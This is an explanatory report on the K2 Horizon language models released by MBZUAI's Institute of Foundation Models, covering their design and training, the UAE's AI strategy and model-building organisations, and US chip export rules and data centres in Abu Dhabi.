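# K2 Horizon and the United Arab Emirates' strategy of fully open AI

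## What K2 Horizon is and who made it

K2 Horizon is a family of six large language models, programs that take in text and write more of it. The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), a laboratory of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, released it on 3 September 2026. The smallest model has 0.9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the largest has 375 billion. Under the Apache 2.0 licence, anyone may download the models, change them and build products on them for free. IFM also promised to release the training data, the code and the saved development history of each model, which few developers do. MBZUAI (2026) announced K2 Horizon as the largest "fully open" release in the history of AI, but Cornelißen (2026) pointed out that the training data was still missing the next day.

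### The six models

IFM built the six models for different machines. In the table, context length is the amount of text a model can take in at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Model | Parameters in use per token | Size of the weights | Context length | Intended hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | all | 2.2 GB | 128K tokens | watches, glasses, phones |
| 3.7B | all | 10 GB | 512K tokens | phones, home computers |
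| 7B | all | 18 GB | 512K tokens | phones, home computers |
| 32B | all | 70 GB | 512K tokens | laptops, workstations, an organisation's own servers |
| 36B-A4B | about 4.7 billion | 75 GB | 512K tokens | workstations, an organisation's own servers |
| 375B-A23B | about 23.6 billion | 758 GB | 512K tokens | servers with several AI chips |

MBZUAI's announcement says the smallest model runs on a watch, while *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report by IFM's researchers, who sign as the K2 Team, refers more modestly to phones and other devices with little memory. At 18 GB, the 7B model is too large for the working memory of most phones, which qualifies the claim that it runs on one. IFM also offers compressed copies, with each number rounded from 16 bits to 8 or 4, and a 4-bit copy takes up roughly a quarter of the space.

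A context of 512K is 524,288 tokens, or roughly 400,000 English words. Longer texts take more memory to process, so IFM limited the 0.9B model to a quarter of that length so that it could run on a phone. The technology site tbreak reported a limit of only 131,072 tokens for the flagship 375B model, but that figure is a setting in the launch command for vLLM, a widely used program for running models. vLLM's *IFM/K2-Horizon-375B* lists the limit as the full 524,288.

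### How the models work

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Common words are usually one token, while rare words are usually several. K2 Horizon's tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of at most three digits, so 1234567 takes up at least three tokens.

The model itself is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. The calculation uses the tokens so far to give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Most of a download is weights. vLLM's *IFM/K2-Horizon-0.9B* lists 1.08 billion of them for the smallest model, which at two bytes each come to the 2.2 GB in the table.

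Training sets the model's weights. The training software runs the model over existing text, compares each predicted token with the actual next one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. If the text reads "2+2=4", the adjustment makes "4" more likely after "2+2=". In pre-training, the flagship's first and longest stage, IFM did this in 450,000 steps of about 34 million tokens each, or about 15.1 trillion tokens in total. In mid-training, IFM used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text and extended the model's context from 8K to 512K tokens. In post-training, the model attempted tasks such as searching for information or using software tools, a checking program scored the results, and the training reinforced whatever had succeeded. A last round of training on worked demonstrations filled gaps found in testing.

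Training runs of this size often go wrong, which is one reason to save checkpoints, or copies of the model's weights. IFM saved one about every 250 steps. Shortly after step 84,000, the flagship's loss, a measure of its prediction error, jumped from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed high for over a hundred steps. IFM went back about 2,500 steps to an earlier checkpoint and resumed training from there, and the loss did not jump again. To save storage, IFM deleted most checkpoints as training went on, usually keeping one for every 5,000 steps.

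The 375B and 36B models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token, whereas an ordinary "dense" model uses all of them. The 375B flagship has 61 layers, 58 of which each contain 192 separate blocks of weights, called experts. In each of these 58 layers, a small router selects 8 experts for each token, and one further block processes every token. The flagship therefore stores 375 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion, around 6 percent, for each token. The "A23B" in its name refers to these active parameters. The 36B model also applies this idea to attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the ones before it, using a router that selects 4 of 64 blocks. IFM calls this design Mixture-of-Value Attention, or MoVA.

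A mixture of experts reduces calculation but not memory use, because the next token may need different experts and all of them have to be kept in memory. IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, the instructions that accompany one version of the flagship, recommends running the uncompressed model on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Each chip has 141 GB of memory, for a total of 1,128 GB, which is enough for the 758 GB of weights and the text in progress. A company or a university department could afford such a server, but it is far beyond what a household owns.

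Parameter counts for the same model vary from page to page because IFM's model names leave out the two tables that translate tokens into numbers and numbers back into tokens. With those tables included, the flagship has 379 billion parameters and uses 26.7 billion per token, which are the figures vLLM gives. The omission matters more for the small models. The 3.7B model has 5.1 billion parameters, a third more than its name suggests. The 0.9B model uses a vocabulary of 64,256 tokens, while the other five use 250,624. With the larger vocabulary, its two tables would have needed about 0.77 billion parameters, nearly as many as the rest of the model.

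Much of K2 Horizon's training text is synthetic, meaning that other models wrote it. The K2 Team report using about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in pre-training alone. For mathematics, they collected some 250 million problems and had Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and GPT-OSS-120B, from OpenAI, write out solutions. They joined each problem, its reasoning and its answer into a single document, which K2 Horizon learned to predict token by token like any web page. Training on a stronger model's outputs is usually called distillation, and Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B were the teacher models. IFM did not check most of the solutions. The K2 Team argue that a document containing "2+2=5" has one wrong token among many good ones, and that discarding the document would waste the rest.

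### Closed, open-weight and fully open

The value of IFM's promise depends on what users can do with a model, and that varies a great deal between developers.

Users can access a closed model only by sending requests over the internet, through an app or a paid programming interface (API). The developer keeps the weights and can raise the price, alter the model or end the service. MEA Tech Watch's *Abu Dhabi's IFM releases six fully open AI models* gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of companies that generally keep their most capable models closed.

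Users can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it. A hospital could train the model further on its own records without the records leaving the building. The hospital's copy would keep working even if the developer went bankrupt or fell under sanctions. But the hospital could not find out what data the developer had trained the model on.

A fully open model comes with its training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), so that outsiders can inspect how the developer made it and, in principle, reproduce it. If they suspect that a high test score came from test questions in the training data, they can search the data for those questions. They can also use the checkpoints to see how the model changed during training, which the final weights alone don't show. In *LLM360*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) ran four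 standard tests on all 360 checkpoints of Amber, a model of 6.7 billion parameters that they had trained for the purpose. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell at first and rose only later. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, seemed to get worse as training went on.

Partial disclosure may not be enough to reproduce a model. In 2023 Meta described the mix of data used to train its first LLaMA model but did not release the code that processed it. Other groups rebuilt the data from that description, but Liu and colleagues noted that the models trained on it did not fully match LLaMA's scores. Some step in the processing or training was probably missing. Liu and colleagues therefore set a standard that requires releasing all the training code and settings, the exact pre-training data, every intermediate checkpoint and the measurements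 taken during training. The K2 Team say that K2 Horizon follows this standard.

Even with a complete release, few organisations can afford the computing to repeat a training run of 15 trillion tokens, a reservation tbreak also raised when K2 Horizon was released. In practice most outsiders will inspect the data, rerun the tests or retrain one of the small models. Several companies, including Amazon's cloud division, offer K2 Horizon through an API, so people can use it without running it themselves, much as they would a closed model. The terms for openness are also used loosely. vLLM's pages describe the family as "open-weight", while MBZUAI insists on "fully open".

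### The university, the laboratory and LLM360

MBZUAI is a public university that opened in 2020. It is generally considered the first university in the world devoted to AI (Combs, 2026, *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*). Eric Xing, an American computer scientist born in Shanghai, has been its president since 2021. He is also a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and a co-founder of the AI company Petuum.

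Xing also founded IFM, which the university launched on 22 May 2025 at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California. According to MBZUAI (2025), the institute combined a laboratory in nearby Sunnyvale with previously announced sites in Paris and Abu Dhabi. Its headquarters are in Abu Dhabi. *About the Institute of Foundation Models* gives its mission as producing the world's leading models for language, images and specialised fields. Hector Liu directs the Sunnyvale laboratory, and he and Xing are the contacts for the K2 Horizon report.

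The commitment to openness is older than the institute. Liu, who publishes as Zhengzhong Liu, and Xing started the LLM360 research initiative in December 2023 with colleagues, most of them at Petuum or MBZUAI. The number stands for openness "from all angles" and for the 360 checkpoints and portions of data released with Amber. The name K2 also comes from LLM360. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 65-billion-parameter model that the team released with 140 intermediate checkpoints and the exact order of its training data. K2 Horizon is a later member of that model family, which is one of several the Emirates have produced.

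A headline about "K2" may mean K2 Horizon or Kimi K2, a separate model from Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing. The two product lines share little besides the name, but IFM did use Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a teacher model in the last stage of training K2 Horizon, to generate tasks and demonstrations of how to carry them out.

MBZUAI presented IFM at its launch as part of the UAE's long-term plan to diversify its economy by building knowledge-based industries. At the release of K2 Horizon, Xing similarly praised "a country that decided to build AI rather than wait for it". Yet a government that pays for a new industry normally expects to sell what the industry makes, or at least to keep rivals from getting it for free. The Apache licence lets a company in Bangalore or Shenzhen build a paid service on the 375B model without paying the UAE, and a competing laboratory can use the data and code to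 study how IFM made it. This raises the question of what the UAE gains by giving away the model, its data and its method.

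## The UAE's AI strategy and its earlier models

The UAE's leaders have published a series of AI plans since 2017. They want a stronger reputation, more skilled workers and an economy less tied to oil, and a free model might help with all of these. But none of the known targets in the plans concerns open models.

### The state's plans

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, and both the federal government and the individual emirates make AI policy. According to the UAE Government's *UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, the federal government launched its AI strategy in October 2017. That month the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, who also rules Dubai, appointed Omar Sultan Al Olama as the world's first minister for AI. The UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031* later set out the details. It aims to make the country one of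 the leading nations in AI by 2031, and its eight objectives cover reputation, industry, start-ups, government services, talent, research, data and regulation.

The strategy's best-known figure, up to AED 335 billion (about $91 billion) in extra growth, is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The planners estimated how much each industry's output would rise if businesses automated everything the technology of the time allowed. The consultancy PwC, working from yearly productivity gains, estimated that AI would add AED 353 billion by 2030, or 13.6 percent of GDP. Rasheed's *UAE puts AI at the core of future economy* gives a figure of 20 percent of GDP by 2031, which does not appear in the strategy. The targets an outsider could check are much smaller. The government wanted to teach AI skills to a third of each year's graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, about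 2,000 students, and to train every senior official.

Openness in the strategy means open data and open research. The UAE had released 537 government data sets at the time, compared with more than 10,000 in Canada, and it wanted to become a leader in open data for training AI. It also planned a free digital library of research in English and Arabic. In his foreword, Al Olama expected the technology itself to bring in income from "licensing and export overseas". K2 Horizon fits the plans for sharing data and research, but not the plan for licensing income. Al Olama also wrote, "The UAE will build an AI economy, not wait for one", a line Eric Xing repeated almost word for word when MBZUAI released K2 Horizon.

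Abu Dhabi, the capital and the richest emirate, has its own plan. *Abu Dhabi to be the world's first fully AI-native government*, from the emirate's Department of Government Enablement, sets out AED 13 billion (about $3.5 billion) of spending from 2025 to 2027. The emirate intends to automate all government processes, introduce more than 200 AI "solutions" and move all government computing to a sovereign cloud, meaning data centres under the state's control. It expects the plan to add AED 24 billion to its GDP by 2027 and create more than 5,000 jobs. The targets are numerical and have a deadline, but a "solution" could be anything from a simple chatbot to a system that handles tax returns.

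The newest plan is federal. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed announced that agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, would transform half of the federal government's sectors, services and processes within two years. The Cabinet approved a strategy for this in November. Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*, lists its main targets:

- train 80,000 federal employees in AI;
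- cut the time needed for government operations and for developing strategies by at least half;
- improve the quality and accuracy of the government's work by 90 percent;
- run at least 90 percent of agentic models and systems on secure government infrastructure.

Ministries can measure time saved if they know how long the work took before. A 90 percent improvement in quality is much harder to check, because the result depends on how they define quality. The infrastructure target is the most relevant to K2 Horizon, because the government could run the model on its own servers. A supplier of closed models could also agree to install one there.

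### Who builds the models and who decides

The organisations that build the UAE's AI models are based in Abu Dhabi, whose ruler, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's president. The federal minister for AI does not run them.

| Organisation | Role in AI | Who leads or controls it |
|---|---|---|
| MBZUAI | University; its institute IFM builds the K2 models | Khaldoon Al Mubarak chairs its board |
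| Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | Research centre; builds the Falcon models | Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), a government body |
| G42 | Technology group; runs data centres, sells AI services, helped build Jais | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs it; the state fund Mubadala and Microsoft own shares |
| MGX | Investment company; owns a stake in OpenAI | Mubadala and G42 founded it; Sheikh Tahnoon chairs it |
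| Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council | Sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy | Sheikh Tahnoon chairs it |

Sheikh Tahnoon is the president's brother and the UAE's national security adviser. Al Mubarak runs Mubadala. When the president created the AI council in January 2024, its members included Al Mubarak, G42 head Peng Xiao and ATRC head Faisal Al Bannai, so each of the three model builders had a senior figure on the council that sets policy for all of them. MGX does not build models, but through its stake in OpenAI, Abu Dhabi also stands to profit from a leading developer of closed models.

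Abu Dhabi's 2025–2027 plan divides the work among the three builders. The Department of Government Enablement – Abu Dhabi names MBZUAI as its partner for training people, ATRC (the maker of Falcon) for large language models, and G42 for infrastructure. The plan dates from January 2025, four months before MBZUAI launched IFM, but by then the university's researchers had released a 65-billion-parameter model.

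The UAE probably has several AI model developers because they started with different purposes. TII is a general research centre that also works on subjects such as cryptography and robotics. G42 is a company that could offer an Arabic model to customers in the region. LLM360's researchers wanted models that other scientists could study.

MBZUAI and G42 cooperate more than they compete. They built Jais with the American chip company Cerebras, and the same three organisations announced K2 Think V2 in January 2026. TII and IFM overlap more, because both give away general-purpose models, including small ones for phones and laptops, and both need researchers and computing power. Since neither depends on selling its weights, they mostly compete for staff, state support and attention.

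### From Falcon to K2 Think V2

| Model | Release | Parameters | Licence | What the developers published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | May 2023 | 40 billion | TII's own, then Apache 2.0 | Weights, part of the training data |
| Jais | August 2023 | 13 billion | Apache 2.0 | Weights |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | TII's own, with limits on hosting | Weights |
| K2-65B | May 2024 | 65 billion | Apache 2.0 | Weights, data, code, 140 checkpoints |
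| K2 Think | September 2025 | 32 billion | Apache 2.0 | Weights, code, data for the last training stage |
| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 70 billion | Apache 2.0 | Weights, data, checkpoints, training details |
| K2 Think V2 | January 2026 | 70 billion | Apache 2.0 | The same, plus data and methods for reasoning |

Falcon made the UAE known as a developer of language models. TII at first wanted commercial users of Falcon 40B to pay a 10 percent royalty on revenue above $1 million, but within days it dropped the royalty and adopted the Apache licence. It also published about 600 billion of the roughly 5 trillion tokens of web text it had collected for training, so outsiders could study a sample of the data but could not repeat the training.

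Falcon 180B was larger and came with more restrictions. A company could run it for its own purposes, but needed TII's permission to sell access to it through an API. K2 Horizon's licence has no such limit. TII kept using its own licences for later Falcon models, such as Falcon 3 in December 2024 and Falcon-H1 in May 2025. These licences are based on Apache 2.0 but add a list of forbidden uses.

Jais, named after the UAE's highest mountain, was built for Arabic, which has far less text online than English. Its developers trained the first version on 395 billion tokens, including 116 billion in Arabic, and used English for much of the rest to make up for the shortage. They later made a 70-billion-parameter version by training Meta's Llama 2 further on mostly Arabic text. Jais had a permissive licence, but outsiders could not inspect its full training data.

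K2-65B, from LLM360, was the first large Emirati model released with nearly everything used to make it. The next model with the K2 name, K2 Think, was less open. IFM and G42 made it by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B to solve problems step by step. They published their data and code for that stage, but Alibaba had not published the data from the far longer first stage of training, so nobody outside Alibaba could examine most of the data used to train K2 Think.

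IFM replaced the borrowed base with K2-V2, a dense model it trained from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens of mostly human-written text, with extra attention to Arabic (K2 Team, *K2-V2*, 2025). IFM also released the training data and the history of the training run, which the K2 Team argue helps companies as well as scientists. For example, when a bank trains a model further on its own documents, the model may lose some of its earlier skills. The bank can limit the loss by mixing in some of the original training text, but only if it knows what that text was.

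*K2-V2* (2025), a post on MBZUAI's website, overstates when it calls the model the only fully open one that performs well and can be reproduced. The K2 Team's own report includes a comparison with Olmo 3.1, a recent fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Olmo is smaller, at 32 billion parameters, and the K2 Team claim better results, but it is a serious model.

In January 2026 IFM trained K2-V2 further on reasoning problems and released the result as K2 Think V2. MBZUAI (2026) announced it as the first K2 Think model that is open "from end-to-end", from the first training data to the final tests. MBZUAI also called it "fully sovereign", a term whose meaning depends on whether using outside models and chips counts against sovereignty.

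The K2 models did not become steadily more open, although the announcement of K2 Horizon describes a family that "moved progressively toward end-to-end transparency". K2-65B was already open in 2024, K2 Think was less open in 2025, and K2-V2 returned to the earlier standard. IFM has since applied that standard to more and larger models. TII has kept to a narrower kind of openness, so full openness is the policy of one Emirati laboratory and not of the state as a whole.

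### What the state could gain from a free model

#### Researchers

The UAE officially aims to attract researchers. Its national strategy says the country "has not yet established a strong academic tradition" and must find talent in other ways. About 0.19 percent of the UAE's population worked as full-time researchers, compared with 0.42 percent in the United States. An open project might appeal to researchers who want to publish their work and have others build on it, though this is an inference that the strategy does not make.

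IFM has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, which MBZUAI says draw talent from the world's leading AI centres. A researcher can therefore work on K2 without moving to the Emirates, and if that person leaves for a Californian company, the UAE keeps the model but loses their expertise. The announcement gives no staff numbers for the offices, so it is hard to tell how much of the expertise is in Abu Dhabi.

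#### Standing abroad

Reputation is the first of the national strategy's eight objectives, and MBZUAI says K2 Horizon "cements the UAE's leadership" in AI. A free model can spread further than a paid one because people who can't pay can still download it. It also gives foreign researchers a reason to read and cite the UAE's work. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, evaluated K2-V2 soon after its release, which suggests IFM was getting attention outside the Gulf.

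The strategy describes reputation mostly as a way to attract talent and investment, and says this objective depends heavily on the other seven. Neither the strategy nor MBZUAI's announcement contains evidence that free models bring the UAE goodwill among other governments, so any such effect is an inference.

#### Use at home

MBZUAI suggests the smallest K2 Horizon model for energy, logistics, healthcare and public services, and the national strategy lists similar priorities. But so far, the government's announced suppliers are mostly other organisations. In November 2026 it named the first 17 partners of FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies can build and run AI agents. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) identifies five of them as Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Google Cloud and the Emirati company Arabic.AI. Mira, an assistant that people will use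 to access government services, is due to start in March 2027. According to the UAE Government, Abu Dhabi is building its sovereign cloud with Microsoft and Core42, a G42 company, to handle more than 11 million digital interactions a day.

Abu Dhabi also signed four agreements with OpenAI in November. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) reports that they cover government services, energy, investment and education. A related pilot will use AI to help check applications to import food, with officials making the final decisions. MBZUAI promotes K2 Horizon for this kind of work. Ministries may adopt K2 Horizon alongside OpenAI's products, because FedAI is meant to offer a choice of models, but there is little public evidence of this.

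MBZUAI has a clearer role in training the people who will use these systems. The university says it is training 80,000 federal employees "as agentic AI experts" in partnership with the Federal Authority for Government Human Resources. Ata (2026), in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*, lists nine companies that will help with courses, laboratories and workshops: Etisalat, Inception42, Presight, ai71, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Accenture. Several of them sell AI products that compete with a free model.

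The government is also training trainers. Al Bayan's *إطلاق الدفعة الأولى من برنامج تدريب المدربين لمشروع الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد* (2026) reported that the first group started on 3 September, the day MBZUAI released K2 Horizon. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister in charge of the wider project, set a target of 1,000 Emirati trainers from 50 federal bodies, or one for every 80 employees. At that ratio, most employees will probably learn to use AI tools competently, which is useful but well short of expertise. The figure of 80,000 employees is also a target, and doesn't measure how many people have finished the training or what they can do afterwards.

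The state has good reason to run the programme with or without K2 Horizon. When the national strategy was published, about 70 percent of working Emiratis had public sector jobs, and the strategy cited an estimate that automation could affect around 125,000 administrative and government jobs held by UAE nationals. MBZUAI also teaches people from industry. *MBZUAI trains Emirati engineers to use AI in satellite technology* (The National, November 2026) reported that staff from the satellite company Space42 and the state oil company Adnoc were among the first students on its applied AI programme. All this makes the university valuable to the state, but it is not evidence that the state uses its models.

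#### Less dependence on foreign suppliers

MBZUAI called K2 Think V2 a milestone for the UAE's "technological sovereignty", so sovereignty is also an official aim. An Emirati ministry that holds a model's weights can keep using the model without a foreign supplier's consent.

But the ministry would be just as safe if IFM kept those weights secret from everyone else. It could also download a Chinese open-weight model for free. The K2 project gives the UAE a group of people who can train a large model, and a record of the data they used. Publishing that record lets outsiders find mistakes, which may make the model more trustworthy at home. The project does not reduce the country's need for American chips, which it can import only with licences from Washington.

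#### An economy beyond oil

Under its national strategy, the UAE hopes that developing AI will help diversify its economy, and Combs describes K2 Horizon as part of that effort. The models carry no licence fees, so any income has to come from elsewhere. Local companies could build products on them without paying a foreign developer. The UAE's own providers and several foreign ones can charge for running the models in data centres. A strong research laboratory might also attract investment from foreign companies.

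These routes are plausible but mostly inferences about what could happen. MBZUAI's announcement gives no estimate of jobs or revenue from K2 Horizon. An Emirati start-up gets the same files as its competitors abroad, so it would benefit most if it could easily hire or consult the people who made the models.

### Too many models, or mainly prestige?

One could object that a country of about ten million people doesn't need three organisations building language models. Under the national strategy, the UAE should focus on areas where it can have unique strengths, and building general-purpose models is one of the most crowded fields in AI. If TII and IFM each assemble their own data, engineers and computing power, both may have too little to match the leading companies. If ministries then buy American products, the main effect of the free models might be publicity.

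The duplication is smaller than the number of model names suggests. IFM's engineers worked on Jais, G42 helped make K2 Think, and IFM reused text from earlier LLM360 projects to train K2-V2. Having several teams also gives the state some protection against failure, because one can succeed where another fails. When IFM needed a base model to replace Qwen, for example, it had people with the experience to train one. Still, this doesn't explain why TII and IFM both need to make general-purpose models for phones and laptops.

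Prestige is hard to separate from the state's other aims, since the UAE openly wants a reputation that will attract researchers and investors. A widely used free model could help build that reputation even if no ministry used it. The stronger claims about independence and a new economy need different evidence, such as government services that run on K2 Horizon or companies that earn money from it.

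## American chips and data centres in Abu Dhabi

The UAE has to import the machines that run even the models it owns outright. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train large models, including the H200s that IFM used for K2 Horizon. Since 2023, exporters have needed a US government licence to send Nvidia's best chips to the UAE. The terms of those licences have influenced who builds data centres in Abu Dhabi, who invests in them and which customers they can serve.

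### How a chip reaches the UAE

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, handles the licences. The exporter first classifies the chip by its processing speed, and the H200 is well above the threshold for control. The exporter then tells BIS which organisation will receive the chips and who will use them. BIS can refuse the application or attach conditions, such as conditions on building security or customers. The controls continue after delivery, so an Emirati buyer may need permission to ship a chip abroad or pass it to another company inside the UAE.

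American officials worry mainly about China, to which the US restricts sales of advanced chips. A buyer could smuggle chips into China, or keep them in Abu Dhabi and rent computing time to a Chinese company over the internet. Renting is harder to detect, and American rules did not clearly forbid it until November 2026.

### How G42 cut its ties with China

The technology group G42 was the most likely Emirati buyer, but it had used equipment from Huawei and owned shares in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, which created TikTok. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that G42 could not work with both sides and would phase out Chinese hardware. A month later the chairman of the US House of Representatives' committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting G42. In February 2024 G42's investment arm said it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies.

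Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April in return for a minority stake and a board seat for Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud, and the two companies signed security assurances they had worked out with both governments. Microsoft later said it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips into the UAE under licences from the Biden administration, and that in September 2025 it received licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more. The A100, which dates from 2020, is used as a unit of measurement. The number of physical chips is much smaller because newer ones are many times faster.

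In a later deal with the United States, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other advanced technology, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The break with China is clearer in hardware and investment than in software, since IFM still used Chinese models as teachers for K2 Horizon.

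### The agreement of May 2025 and the rule of July 2026

On 15 May 2025, during Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt data centre campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such project outside the United States, with G42 leading a consortium of American partners. The two governments also signed a framework for AI cooperation. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that a preliminary agreement in 2025 would let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips.

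That figure was a limit on future sales, and approvals came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which are newer and faster than the H200.

A much broader change followed on 10 July 2026, when BIS moved the UAE into a group of countries made up mostly of NATO members and other close allies. The move would normally have ended most licence requirements for AI chips, but BIS kept them for the UAE and exempted only the organisations on a list. The table follows the text of the rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

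| Recipient in the UAE | Licence for AI chips | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Not needed | Excludes state-owned companies and agencies' contractors and grantees |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Not needed | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Not needed | No expiry date |
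| MGX, the state-backed investment company | Needed | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Everyone else | Needed | Can ask to join the list |

To keep their status after April 2027, G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" or apply for new approval. BIS does not define the phrase, as the law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). It could mean moving the headquarters, registering in the United States or selling a majority of the shares. Five days after the rule took effect, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering a sale of shares to American investors. It is unclear whether a minority sale would satisfy BIS. If the condition stays in place, G42, the company at the centre of the UAE's plan for sovereign AI, will have to come under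 American ownership or law, or ask Washington again for permission to import chips freely.

MBZUAI is not on the list by name. As a public university, it might count as a government agency and be able to buy chips without a licence, or as a grantee and need one. It could ask BIS to add it to the list, and the Secretary of Commerce would then have 30 days to decide. It could also rent computing power from G42 or from an American cloud company that already has approval.

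Approval does not remove every restriction. Since 19 November 2026 exporters have also needed a licence to supply chips for any data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is roughly 760 H200s. The July exemptions explicitly do not override the part of BIS's regulations that contains this control, so G42 would apparently need a licence to serve a large Chinese customer with American chips. Operators that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days.

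### The argument in Washington

BIS justified the July rule mainly on military and commercial grounds. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's support during the American and Israeli war against Iran and its commitment to prevent the diversion of sensitive technology. The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to match its domestic spending on AI infrastructure with investment in American data centres. A BIS export control officer stationed in the country works with local authorities to monitor shipments.

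Supporters also make a strategic argument. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, defended the 2025 agreement by saying that refusing to sell chips to US partners would drive them towards Chinese suppliers. Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, which gains directly from the July rule, argued that the rule would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary on it inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, said the rule built on decades of cooperation (Aletihad, 2026, *UAE welcomes US decision to ease export controls*).

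Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected, citing reported concerns that sensitive technology could reach China. She also said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family. MGX had separately used that company's digital currency, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Warren wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule.

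Inspections, customer checks and the November rule could reduce the risk of diversion, though they depend on BIS knowing who uses the chips. They would not settle whether private business influenced the decision to approve G42. Freifeld also notes that the UAE is the only country in its new group that does not belong to any of the multilateral export control regimes, through which members coordinate their restrictions on sensitive goods. Washington is therefore relying more heavily on its bilateral agreements and on the UAE's own controls. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new system would end the arguments within the administration over licences for companies like G42. That makes supplies more predictable, but it also removes a chance for officials to object to a particular shipment.

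### Stargate UAE and the 5-gigawatt campus

A data centre's capacity is usually given in megawatts of electrical power, which limits how many chips it can run. G42 is building Stargate UAE, the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Nvidia is supplying the chips, and SoftBank and Cisco are also partners. Stargate UAE will cost about $30 billion.

| Facility | Capacity | State in late 2026 |
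|---|---|---|
| All data centres in the UAE | 476 MW | Operating |
| Stargate UAE, first part | 200 MW | Due before the end of 2026 |
| Stargate UAE, complete | 1,000 MW | Under construction |
| UAE–US AI Campus, complete | 5,000 MW | Planned |

The 476-megawatt figure comes from Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026) and covers every kind of data centre, including those that host websites or company records. The full campus would have more than ten times that capacity. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) estimates that the campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the UAE currently does.

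By late 2026 there was little sign that Stargate UAE had started operating. On 26 October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the first 200 megawatts as expected during the year. A company press release on 17 November, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), also described the opening as still to come.

A GB300, with its share of the server and cooling, draws very roughly 2 kilowatts, so 200 megawatts could run about 100,000 of them. That is nearly three times the number G42 received permission to buy in November 2025. American companies could supply the rest, and OpenAI and Oracle no longer need licences to do so. Nvidia gains a large customer from the project, while OpenAI and Oracle gain computing capacity close to customers in the Gulf and South Asia.

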